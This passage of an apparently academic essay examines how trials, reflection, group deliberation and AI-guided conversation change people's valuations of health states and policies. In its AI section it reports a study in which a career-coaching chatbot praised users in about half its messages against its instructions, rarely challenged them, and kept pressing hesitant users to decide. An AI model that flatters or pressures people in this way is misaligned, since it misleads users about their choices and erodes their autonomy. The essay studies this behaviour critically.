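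Even the study with 12 comparison companies can't show what a four-day week would do for a typical workforce. The companies had volunteered, and HealthDay's *Four-day work week benefits workers, employers, study says* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that these companies may already have cared more about their employees' well-being. Employees who hoped to keep their free day had a reason to give good ratings. The reorganisation may also have helped, since workers can enjoy having fewer pointless meetings with or without Friday off.

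An earlier version of the study, *Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being?* by Fan, Schor and colleagues (2023), lists four-day-week campaign groups as partners. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* (2025) shows that the journal first rejected the paper, then reconsidered it after an appeal. A trial run by a less interested party would be more convincing, though neither fact shows that the results are wrong.

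In the British pilot, researchers also asked employees how much more pay they would need to go back to a five-day week, and 15% said that no amount would be enough. Few can have meant this literally, and refusing an imaginary offer has no consequences. The question also favours the shorter week, because people must name a price for giving up something they already have. A five-day worker who wants Fridays off would instead have to name a pay cut, which can't exceed her salary.

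### A test run for a spinal implant

Spinal cord stimulation treats chronic pain with electrical pulses from leads placed near the spinal cord. Before implanting a permanent device, doctors usually connect the leads to a stimulator outside the body for several days and proceed only if the patient gets enough relief, typically a halving of pain. This is the most direct kind of preview, because patients try the treatment on their own pain.

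Eldabe, Duarte and colleagues (2020), in *Does a screening trial for spinal cord stimulation … have clinical utility and cost-effectiveness?*, tested whether a screening trial helps. In their study, TRIAL-STIM, they randomly assigned 105 patients at three British hospital centres to have either a screening trial first or the implant straight away. Of the 47 patients who had the screening trial, which lasted nine days on average, 42 passed and got the implant.

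| | Screening trial first | Implant straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain at the start (0 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average pain after six months | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Pain at least halved after six months | 37% | 40% |
| Pain at least halved after three years | 33% | 31% |

Neither the six-month comparison nor the three-year follow-up by Eldabe, Nevitt and colleagues (2022) showed a significant difference in pain. The screening trial brought a small gain in quality-adjusted life years, but each one gained cost £78,895, far above NICE's usual limit.

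The screening trial made so little difference because almost everyone passed it. Among the patients followed for six months, all 15 whose pain had at least halved had passed, but so had 24 of the 26 whose pain had not. Only 38% of those who passed got that much relief, so a good result after nine days was a far too optimistic forecast of life with the implant.

Some caution is necessary because only 66 patients remained after three years, and three of the five who failed the screening trial had dropped out by six months. With so few patients, the study could have missed a modest benefit from screening. Screening may also work better in some American clinics, where far fewer patients pass. The study had independent funding, but several of its researchers had received consultancy fees from the devices' makers, which might sell more if doctors skipped the screening.

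A trial of a few days is a poor guide to years with an implant. Eldabe and colleagues note that patients may still have pain from the procedure. Wiśniewski, Szczupak and Marcinkowska (2026), in *Towards Selective Trial Stimulation in Spinal Cord Stimulation*, add that novelty, attention from staff and high hopes can relieve pain for a while, whereas lasting relief may depend on changes in the nervous system that take weeks or months.

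Relief also fades. Pramhas, Boryshchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up*, studied 71 patients in Vienna who had passed a screening trial. Their pain fell by 3.52 points on a ten-point scale during the trial, but after an average of 4.4 years it was only 1.94 points below its starting level. The later figure relies partly on statistical estimates, because only 28 patients returned their follow-up diaries. Some decline was likely anyway, because doctors selected these patients partly for their good trial results, and a few of those results would have been luck.

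Patients can still learn things from a screening trial that a pain score misses. Wiśniewski and colleagues point out that a patient may find the sensation unpleasant even though it relieves pain, or discover that she can't manage the controls. But patients don't necessarily want the preview. *To Trial or Not to Trial Before Spinal Cord Stimulation* (Chadwick, McNaughton and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with TRIAL-STIM patients. When asked beforehand, 26 of 31 strongly preferred a single operation, as did 21 of 23 afterwards. They described the trial phase as disruptive and worrying.

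TRIAL-STIM tested whether a trial period led to better treatment, not whether it helped people answer a welfare question. It is still relevant because it followed people long enough to compare the preview with what came later. A patient who completed a time trade-off on day nine would be valuing ten years with the implant when it seemed to work unusually well, and so would make the opposite mistake to the blindfolded students.

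### Why people may want to keep what they have tried

People can also come to favour what they have tried without learning anything about it. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. The economist Jack Knetsch demonstrated it in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). He gave some students a coffee mug and others a bar of chocolate. When offered a swap, 89% of those with a mug and 90% of those with chocolate kept what they had. When a third group chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

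The share of students who preferred the mug to the chocolate ranged from 10% to 89%, depending on what Knetsch had handed them. They already knew what mugs and chocolate were like, and a few minutes of ownership can hardly have taught them more. Economists dispute the cause of this difference, and Plott and Zeiler's results suggest that some endowment effects come from unfamiliarity with the task. Still, anyone running a trial has to consider that it may create the preference it appears to reveal.

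Status quo bias is a wider tendency to favour the present arrangement, even one that nobody owns or chose. Habit strengthens it, because people stop thinking about the alternatives and changing back would take effort. People also like to justify their own choices. A manager who spent months preparing for a four-day week has a reason to think it worked. Stockholm's residents had less to justify, since few had asked for the charge.

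Attachment to a trial arrangement is not always an error. After six months of free Fridays, a father may have agreed to look after his daughter that day, and going back to five days would now seriously disrupt his week. This commitment is part of life with the shorter week, so a welfare question should take it into account. The doubtful part of his attachment is the reluctance to change that he would feel equally under any arrangement.

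Eliasson asks whether it is ethical for politicians to introduce a policy against the public's wishes because voters will be glad of it later. Their later approval is a reasonable defence if they learn from a trial that the policy suits them, but it is little evidence in the policy's favour if they would come to accept almost any policy.

### Separating learning from attachment

Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning which option people try. If half of a group gets Knetsch's mug and half gets the chocolate, the average share who prefer the mug is (89% + 10%)/2, or about 50%. That is fairly close to the 56% who chose the mug when they had neither, because attachment to one option roughly cancels attachment to the other. Stockholm's trial and the four-day-week trials lacked this balance because everyone who tried something new tried the same thing.

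In a crossover, everyone tries both options, and chance decides which comes first. Suppose that employees work a four-day week for six months and a five-day week for six months, and then rate their lives under each. If D is how much better they find the four-day week after experiencing both, and h is the extra credit they give to whatever they did last, then:

Those who finish on four days report D + h.

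Those who finish on five days report D − h.

If the first group rates the four-day week 16 points higher and the second rates it 8 points higher, then D is 12 and h is 4. The calculation assumes that attachment is equally strong for both options and that the order has no other effect. The second assumption might fail, because people in the contact-lens study who began with the most severe lenses gave higher values throughout. Skills also carry over, so a team that learns to hold shorter meetings during its four-day months will probably keep doing so when it returns to five days.

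Crossovers work best when people can switch quickly and completely. Wiśniewski and colleagues describe ECHO-MAC, a randomised crossover that compared two modes of a spinal stimulator. In the closed-loop mode, the device adjusts itself to the response of the patient's nerves. After trying both modes, 88.1% of patients preferred closed-loop. This preference is much harder to attribute to attachment than it would be if patients had used only one mode. But it doesn't show whether they were better off with an implant than without one.

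Researchers can also return people to the old state before asking, as happened by accident in Stockholm. After a shorter-week trial, they could have employees work five days again for two months. They could then ask half what pay rise would make up for staying on five days, and the other half what pay cut they would accept to have Fridays off again. They could ask the same questions of similar workers who had never had the shorter week. If the trial taught people that a free Friday is worth more than they thought, both amounts should be higher among those who had tried it. If they had only grown attached to it, the difference between them and the other workers should shrink as they got used to five days again.

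Waiting also has a drawback, because people forget what they learned as well as what they got used to. Losing a benefit can also make them angry, and they may overstate its value in protest. It would help to ask people during the trial, just after it ends and some months later, and to compare their answers with those of people who never took part. None of this is possible when a change can't be undone or permanently alters what a person cares about.

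## Time to think, written reflection and group discussion

People cannot try out a condition such as a stroke before answering questions about it, but they can take more time to think. In most valuation surveys, people answer within minutes of reading about a condition for the first time. Some researchers have instead given people a night to think, had them write down what matters to them, or brought them together to talk. These methods add little or no new experience, so if a person's expectations change, it is because she has remembered something, worked out a consequence or learned something from someone else.

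### Two valuations in one meeting

Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019), in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, tested whether thinking and talking would change the public's time trade-off values. They held 13 meetings in 2014, each lasting about two hours, with two to seven people. Participants first valued six EQ-5D states on paper. They then worked alone to score how each state would affect their enjoyment, relationships, independence, dignity and activities, and how much of a burden they would be. They also rated how important each of these six consequences was to them.

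In the formula V = 1 − w·b, the scores correspond to what people expect to lose, and the importance ratings to how much they care. After a break, participants discussed their scores and ratings but did not have to agree. They then repeated the time trade-off without seeing their first answers. Of the 62 participants, 57 completed both valuations correctly.

| State | Average before | Average after | People who raised their value | People who lowered it |
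|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain, moderate problems walking | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24 | 15 |
| Moderate pain, moderate problems with usual activities | 0.74 | 0.75 | 21 | 14 |
| Slight or moderate problems of all five kinds | 0.64 | 0.62 | 19 | 23 |
| Severe anxiety or depression, moderate pain, moderate problems with usual activities | 0.30 | 0.27 | 21 | 26 |
| Severe disability, extreme anxiety or depression, moderate pain | 0.07 | 0.01 | 22 | 25 |
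| Severe disability, extreme pain, moderate anxiety or depression | −0.02 | 0.02 | 23 | 22 |

None of the changes in the averages was statistically significant. But about three quarters of the participants changed their value for any given state, and most of those changes were 0.1 or more.

Recordings of the meetings contain little sign that people persuaded one another. Participants disagreed 33 times. They agreed to differ in 19 cases, dropped the subject in nine and reached agreement in five. They remarked on a change of mind 11 times and expressed uncertainty 47 times. A few people did learn something. One had assumed that doctors can control extreme pain and heard from another participant that they sometimes can't. Another had not thought that anxiety or depression affects a person's dignity but came to think it does.

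The two health states with the worst anxiety or depression fell the most in value. This fits the finding by Powell and colleagues that the public underestimates the harm from these problems, but the falls were small enough to be due to chance. Karimi and colleagues compared only the time trade-off values before and after, so the study can't show whether people who changed their answers had changed what they expected or what they cared about.

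### What a stable average hides

The average can barely change even when most people change their answers. For the state with extreme anxiety, 22 of the 57 people raised their value and 25 lowered it. If each of them had changed it by exactly 0.2, the average would have fallen by 3 × 0.2/57, or about 0.01. Karimi and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveys without discussion are good enough for an agency that uses only the average. The individual changes would still matter to a doctor who bases a treatment decision on one patient's answer.

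The individual changes could have several causes. Someone who learns that pain is hard to control has reason to lower her value, while someone who remembers an uncle who coped well has reason to raise his. But people also give different answers when they answer a difficult question twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. The study had no control group that repeated the valuation without the discussion, so it can't separate learning from this ordinary variation.

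Two trials with control groups suggest that much of the change in people's answers after reflection would have happened without it. In one, Peacock and colleagues (2004) had about 365 people do time trade-offs twice, two to three weeks apart. Between the interviews, a randomly chosen group did written exercises at home and was encouraged to discuss the task with family or friends. Values for some states changed in both groups, and the two groups' second answers differed by only 0.02 on average.

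Shiell and colleagues ran the other trial, in which 92 Australians valued states three times over five weeks. Some received a booklet that set out what their answers implied and invited them to consider whether they still agreed. This is close to the test of showing people their answers and asking which they endorse. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006) reports that the booklet had no detectable effect.

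An average can be stable and still inaccurate, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If nobody in a group knows how people manage in their tenth year without central vision, the members can discuss it for two hours and all still be too pessimistic.

### When discussion moved the average

*Does the process of deliberation change individuals' health state valuations?* (Robinson and Bryan, 2013) used the person trade-off, in which people compare helping one group of patients with helping another. After discussion, 74% of participants changed their valuations, and the averages also moved, mostly downwards.

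Robinson and Bryan's earlier paper, *The Case for Reflection* (2007), reports that 60% of respondents changed at least one person trade-off value, while only 34% changed any time trade-off value. The difference may arise partly because the person trade-off also raises questions of fairness. When people see that their answers would put one group of patients ahead of another, they may revise them without changing their view of life in either condition. The 34% figure is therefore the better guide for questions about welfare.

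Values also fell in two studies in which people had to explain their numbers to one another. McIntosh and colleagues had 193 Canadians display their values on whiteboards, give their reasons and then revise the values if they wished. Values for five of the 12 states changed significantly, and those for severe states were the most likely to fall. Akunne and colleagues asked groups in West Africa to agree on a value for each state, and the agreed values were lower than the members' own averages.

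Recordings of patients raised values, whereas these discussions lowered them. This may be because healthy people can easily point out problems that others in the group missed, but can't add much about how people adapt. Social pressure is another possible explanation. In the study by Karimi and colleagues, participants never saw each other's time trade-off values, and the changes cancelled out.

In a counterexample, Stein and colleagues told 15 people how the whole group had answered, but only 16 of 441 answers changed after discussion. Seven people made these changes, and the group averages rose by about 0.005. The group met five times over six months and valued 41 states with the standard gamble, which asks about risks of death instead of years of life.

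The participants were well educated, with an average age of 64. They could leave their answers unchanged, which is easier than reworking them, but they still valued the discussion highly. One said the others would "all chime in" when somebody had approached the task from the wrong point of view. Correcting a misunderstanding of the task can improve a person's answer even if their beliefs and values stay the same.

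### A night to think about a price

Giving people time to think has had its clearest effect in surveys about purchases. For *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) interviewed 400 people in Hue, Vietnam. Each made six choices between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither. The vaccines were 50%, 70% or 99% effective, lasted three or 20 years, and cost between $0.33 and $12.90. Half chose during the interview, and the others kept the questions overnight and answered the next day.

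The researchers checked for inconsistent answers, such as choosing a more expensive vaccine over an otherwise identical cheaper one, or preferring X to Y and Y to Z but Z to X. People who had the night to think made fewer of these errors, though both groups made surprisingly few. Those who had the night were also willing to pay less, and their choices depended more on the price and on how well the vaccine worked.

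The comparison was imperfect because the researchers finished one set of interviews before starting the other. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), on COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries, warns that answers may depend on when a survey takes place.

However, the result in Hue fits a wider pattern. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, combined the Hue study with studies in India, Mozambique and Bangladesh. Across the four countries, a night to think reduced the average amount people would pay by about 40%. It also made them more certain of their answers, and most of them used the time to consult their spouse or family.

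Cook and colleagues also review earlier surveys. In Nigeria, a night to think cut what people would pay for a public water tap by 37%. In the Philippines, people named higher amounts for better sanitation when the interviewer opened with a higher price, but not if they had a night to think. The opening price is an irrelevant cue, like the one that still influenced the students with lottery tickets after eight rounds of trading. In Ghana, though, extra time had no consistent effect.

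The lower amounts may well be more accurate, because people tend to promise more in surveys than they actually pay. But several things could have lowered them. Away from the interviewer, people may feel less need to please her, which would be a reporting change. They may learn about the vaccine from friends, which would change their beliefs, or remember what else they need to buy. A wife who consults her husband may come back with the household's answer instead of her own. People might also agree with neighbours on an answer they hope will influence the price. Cook and colleagues could not say how much each of these contributed.

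Much of this may not carry over to welfare questions. Someone who says how bad it would be to lose her sight doesn't have to balance a household budget, so remembering the rent overnight would give her no reason to change her answer. She might remember something more relevant, such as a blind grandmother who ran a shop. But Peacock and colleagues gave people weeks rather than one night, and found no sign that encouraging them to use the time made a difference.

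### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll combines information, time and discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe the online version that Stanford University runs:

1. Polling firms recruit a sample meant to represent the population, and chance decides who deliberates and who joins a control group.
2. Everyone answers the survey before seeing any material.
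3. Those who deliberate receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They join small groups, usually of five to 12 people, chosen at random. Software manages the queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone.
6. Everyone answers the survey again. The control group has had no briefing or discussion in between.

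The groups do not have to agree, which is the main difference from a citizens' jury, where a small number of people hear witnesses and make a joint recommendation. Brazier and colleagues suggest adapting the jury to health valuation by having jurors do a time trade-off before the briefing and again after the discussion.

Goyal and colleagues studied two polls, held with the technology company Meta, on rules for virtual worlds and for generative AI. To detect changes in opinion that an average doesn't show, they checked whether people kept their order when ranked by score. For example, if four people score a policy at 1, 4, 6 and 9 and later at 3, 4, 6 and 7, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If their later scores are instead 6, 7, 3 and 4, the average and spread are the same as for 3, 4, 6 and 7, but the two supporters and two sceptics have switched sides.

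Kendall's τ measures this difference. It is the number of pairs of people that keep their order minus the number of pairs that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In the first case all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, two pairs keep it and four swap, so τ is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

People who deliberated changed places more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. The controls also answered twice, so ordinary variation can't easily explain the difference. But τ doesn't show whether people changed places for good reasons, since confused people would change places too. The questions were also about policy, so, as in the Stockholm surveys, a new answer doesn't necessarily mean a new view of what life under a rule would be like.

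Discussion may matter less than the learning and thinking that come before it. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through rainforest. They surveyed the jurors at the start, after the briefing and after the formal discussion. The jurors' opinions changed much more during the briefing, when they visited the road, read about it and heard witnesses, than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads.

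The order of events leaves some doubt about this result, because the discussion came last and so had less left to change. The jurors could also talk during the briefing, and they knew they would soon have to defend their views. But if the result also holds for welfare questions, researchers could spend much less on group meetings and more on better information, including previews like the jurors' visit to the road.

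### Reasons that are easy to put into words

More thought can also make a judgment worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others.

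Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so they write down reasons that come to mind and sound plausible, such as chunkiness, and then adjust their rating to fit those reasons. In the formula, w rises for whatever is easy to put into words.

Health valuation could go wrong in the same way. The comfort of an ordinary evening with friends is harder to write down than "I couldn't read", and a person who leaves it off her list may give too low a value. Karimi and colleagues' exercise reduces this risk by giving everyone the same six consequences, but people may then give too little weight to anything else.

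One objection is that experts have no authority over which jam a student enjoys. A later experiment by Wilson and others avoids this objection by using people's own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice some weeks later. Of these findings, this one is the closest to welfare, though a poster is a small part of anyone's life.

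A better reply is that the students had tasted the jam, so they had a reliable reaction that their reasons could distort. A sighted person has no such reaction to ten years without central vision. Her first answer is probably a reaction to the word "blind", and writing about an ordinary day with that vision loss might improve it. Giving reasons seems most likely to distort answers when people already know the experience, which makes written reflection riskier for patients assigning a value to their own condition than for the public.

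The wording of a prompt can also steer people. *Structured reflection increases intentions to reduce other people's health risks during COVID-19* describes three questions to consider before an activity: whether it would put others at risk, how much that should count, and how much the benefits should count. People who reflected on these questions became more willing to protect others. That may be good for public health, but two of the three questions were about risk. A prompt for a welfare question would need to give equal space to the losses and to what remains of life.

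### Pressure from the group

People in a group may move towards the majority view because they don't want to stand out, or because they hear more arguments for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that people who deliberate with like-minded people tend to become more extreme. *Beyond Polarization* cites a review of 80 papers in which deliberation increased polarization about as often as it reduced it.

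Deliberative polls have some protection against group pressure because they mix people at random, brief them on both sides and don't require agreement. Convergence is weak evidence of pressure, because the control groups in the Meta polls also converged just by answering the survey twice. Among those who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the causes of opinion change in a third poll, in which 617 people at American colleges discussed political reform, climate and the economy. A language model coded 6,232 statements from the discussions. When a group's members spoke more in favour of a proposal, the group's opinions later moved further towards it, and so did those of members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons or examples for their views, but not when they brought in new information.

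The role of good reasons suggests that people were not simply following the majority. But it is puzzling that new information made no difference, since a group should be able to add it. This poll had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because they were already coming to support it.

Group discussion can also lead people to answer a different question. In a pilot described in *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life*, one group refused to weight the aspects of health, and another wanted to weight them all equally. A companion paper, *MCDA-based deliberation to value health states*, reports that participants struggled with the ethics of rationing, and that their backgrounds in public health may have made these concerns more prominent. Equal weights for pain and mobility may express a belief in fairness, but they poorly describe how much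 each would affect a person's life.

People can resist the group more easily when they answer privately and don't expect to explain themselves afterwards. Researchers could measure any remaining pressure by telling some groups that members will see each other's final answers and others that they won't. If only the first groups converge, they are probably conforming. Researchers could also test whether discussion adds anything by comparing the groups with people who receive the same briefing and think alone for as long.

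## Reflection guided by an AI

A person who reflects with an AI has no group to conform to, and unlike a printed form, the AI can ask about what she has just written. It can also interview thousands of people for little money. But because they would all be talking to the same system, a slight bias towards one answer could shift the average of an entire survey, whereas a forceful speaker in a discussion group influences only a few people.

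### From instructions to an answer

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that learns what a person means by a value such as respect. They wanted AI agents to follow one person's values instead of an average of many people's, but a survey about well-being could use the same steps.

In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a simple computer game behaved respectfully. Four characters each owned an orchard, and the main one moved around picking apples and collecting garbage. The process had seven steps:

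1. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-3.5, written instructions that described the game.
2. Software sorted recorded scenes into groups of similar scenes and showed the person the most typical scene from each group.
3. The person said whether the character was respectful in each scene, and why.
4. The model summed up which features of the scenes the person seemed to be using, and suggested others to consider.
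5. The person responded to the summary and the suggestions. Anyone whose view had changed went back and judged the scenes again.
6. The model estimated how the person would judge some new scenes. Software picked the scene with the least certain estimate and asked the person to judge and explain it.
7. The model used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments of further scenes.

For step 6, the researchers measured uncertainty as U = 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". U is 0.9 for a scene with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 for a scene with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The system will probably learn more from asking about the first scene.

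Afterwards, each person labelled 50 scenes. The system predicted the labels with 68% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A version that used people's judgments and explanations but left out the reflective exchange scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The full system scored 65% and the version without the exchange scored 53%. A conventional statistical model scored 79% in that study, but it needed 30 labels from each person instead of six.

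People labelled the test scenes after talking to the AI, so these scores don't show that the conversation revealed what they had thought all along. In interviews, several said that the AI's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. If the AI suggests that picking up garbage shows respect and the person adopts that standard, the transcript then includes it, and the system predicts the person's labels better partly because the conversation changed those labels. Researchers could check for this by also asking for some labels before the conversation.

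Blair and colleagues accept Slovic's view that people construct preferences during the conversation. For a welfare question, this makes step 4 the most delicate. Suppose a woman is imagining life without central vision, and the AI tells her that she seems to care most about not needing help, then asks whether company matters too. She may remember that she has always valued company, or she may give it more weight because the AI brought it up.

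### Choosing the next question

Some systems follow an explicit rule for what to ask next. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built an agent for people facing big life decisions. It sorts each thought a person writes into one of three main categories: feelings and values, outside circumstances, or past experience. It then scores each category by counting the thoughts in it and any details the person adds to them.

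For example, a woman deciding whether to move for a job might write two thoughts about her feelings and add three details, for a score of 5. She might mention the salary once (score 1) and say nothing about past moves (score 0). The agent then either asks about her past experience, to broaden her thinking, or asks her to say more about a topic she hasn't developed, such as the salary.

The researchers tested it with 128 people, half of whom talked to a comparison agent that used the same language model and had the same goals but kept no scores. This agent made people's reflections more alike, with mostly analytical language. The measure counted types of words, so it shows how people wrote more than how they thought. Still, the result points to a serious problem for surveys, because an AI that draws everyone towards reasons that are easy to analyse, as writing down reasons did in the jam experiment,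 may distort every answer in the same direction.

Aiming for equal coverage can also be a mistake. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel had the agent describe the imbalance it had found and ask the person to explain it before changing the subject. They collected 232 explanations from 62 people. In 28% of the explanations, people had deliberately chosen what to focus on. In 20%, they described a personal tendency, such as rationalising bad feelings instead of facing them, and in 14% they named an emotion or need, such as guilt. People often gave different explanations for the same imbalance.

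Someone who talks only about pain when valuing a painful condition may have forgotten to consider the rest of her life. Or she may have judged, perhaps correctly, that extreme pain would leave little room for anything else. An AI that automatically asks about her hobbies would treat both cases as mistakes, but it could tell them apart by asking one extra question.

### Seven minutes before a group discussion

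Google DeepMind tested whether reflecting with an AI prepares people for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short factual briefing on one of three policies and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, allowing police to use live facial recognition, and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

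The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to an AI, some wrote down their reflections, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same activity, and rated it a third time.

The AI and the writing exercise covered the same three questions: what the person thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers gave the AI each person's first rating and instructed it not to persuade, praise or criticise. It could raise one competing consideration but not a series of objections, and it had to keep each reply to two or three sentences. Towards the end it summed up the person's view.

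| | AI conversation | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating after the activity | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Changed between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change after the activity (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change from first rating to last (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video contained no information about the policy, but 17.4% of those who watched it changed their rating. Much of this is probably the ordinary variation that appears whenever people answer twice. The share was about 6 percentage points higher after written reflection, and about 7 points higher still after the AI conversation. People who reflected in writing had the same three questions, so the last 7 points must come from the conversation itself, either because follow-up questions help people think or because the AI influenced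 them.

Discussions after the AI conversations also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of respectful, well-reasoned argument than discussions after the video. The language model that held the conversations also did the scoring, but a second Google model gave the groups similar scores. The index measures how people argue, so it can't show whether their new opinions were better informed.

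### Whether the AI steered people

By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that the AI did not systematically steer people. That inference is weak, because changes of the same size can go in opposite directions. For example, an AI could move one person from 4 to 5 while a discussion moves another from 4 to 3.

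The researchers partly answer this objection by reporting that the direction of change between the first and last ratings did not differ across conditions. On average, people moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting. But the last ratings came after the group discussion, which could have reversed a shift caused by the AI. The discussion also made opinions more extreme in groups whose members already agreed, whichever activity came before it.

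People who had talked to the AI changed by 0.55 points during the discussion, compared with 0.70 for people who had watched the video. The researchers attribute this difference to reflection bringing forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. The figures would also fit if the AI pushed people one way and the group then pulled them back. Comparing the direction of the early changes across conditions for each policy would help distinguish these explanations.

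A welfare survey would probably have no group discussion. People would talk to the AI and then answer, so the survey would record the early change, when ratings had moved 75% further in the AI group than in the video group. The survey would use those answers even if a later discussion would have removed the difference.

One published conversation shows how hard it is to keep questions neutral. A participant who mildly supported the Medicaid requirement told the AI that they couldn't say how it would work in practice, and that health is the greatest source of wealth. The AI then asked how the need to be healthy to work fitted with their principle that people should contribute in return for help. The participant noticed that the argument seemed circular. Their rating stayed at 5 after the conversation and dropped to 4 after the discussion.

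The AI built a fair question from the participant's own words, but the question also contained an argument against the policy. Questions about well-being steer people in the same way. "How would you read your post?" leads a person to think of a loss, while "What would you still enjoy?" leads her to think of what remains.

Some of the early change probably came from learning. People who used the AI rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons higher than the writers did, though only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to look up information, which the AI suggested if they asked it a factual question. But the writers were about twice as likely to admit that they lacked knowledge (41.7% against 21.5%), perhaps because every writer's form included the question, while the AI chose whom to ask. They also rated their understanding of the policy lower than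 the other two groups did. A sighted person about to value blindness should notice how little she knows about it, and a plain form may be better than an AI at helping her do so. However, the writers ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than people who watched the video.

### Career plans and pressure to decide

Another trial, by Soh and colleagues, found that talking to an AI left young adults less settled than filling in an online survey. Participants spent four days choosing a career goal, picking an obstacle and a strategy, planning three steps, and imagining their future selves. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned them to do this either in conversation with an agent based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in the survey. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 completed it.

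In the national sample, people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. They also reported a weaker sense of purpose and meaning in life. But they were more flexible about careers and, a month later, were exploring more options. All the differences were small.

In the conference paper *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited all 17,930 messages from the conversations. The audit team included all four of the trial's researchers. Two people coded a sample of messages, noting for instance whether the agent praised, challenged or asked for a decision. Language models that agreed well enough with them then coded the rest.

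The agent mostly followed instructions about things that are easy to count, but did much worse with instructions about its manner. In the national sample, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit. The researchers had told it not to "automatically validate everything the user says", but it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages. They had also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it did so in 1.2% of its messages, and 55% of participants never got such a question. The students' version had no such instruction, and its rate was almost the same, at 1.1%.

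The agent's praise depended little on what people wrote. It praised them about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a few words, and somewhat more often when they committed to a plan. Anyone who took the praise as a judgment of their plan would have been misled.

Asking again when people hadn't decided was the only behaviour that the audit linked to a worse outcome. The agent asked each person to commit to something about ten times on average, and 45% of these requests included praise. When people replied without deciding, for example by saying that they didn't know or wanted a combination, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these repeated requests got a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others.

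Among 107 participants, those whom the agent asked for decisions more often tended to end the programme with more doubt about their careers. Each additional standard deviation of decision requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after adjustment for initial doubt, age and gender. This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The association was in the same direction among the students, but it was weaker and could easily be due to chance.

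This link is observational, so it doesn't show that pressure caused the doubt. The agent asked again when people hesitated, and people who hesitate may end up doubtful however an AI treats them. Adjusting for doubt at the start helps, but it can't account for all of a person's indecision. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to an agent that asks once or one that repeats the question.

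That experiment would be especially useful for health valuation, because interviewers using the time trade-off method repeatedly ask people to decide. If an AI kept asking people who refuse to trade any years, they might give a number, but perhaps only to end the conversation.

### Socratic dialogue about politics

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. An AI asked people to state the arguments that supported their position on divisive American issues, in a style the paper calls Socratic dialogue.

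The first experiment was about gun regulation on mental health grounds. It compared Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the other three. The comparison with the grammar condition shows that simply using an AI was not enough to produce the effect.

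The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Again, people with extreme positions became more moderate. They also changed their behaviour, giving more money across party lines and endorsing fewer extreme comments. A wish to please the researcher could explain a changed rating more easily than a donation.

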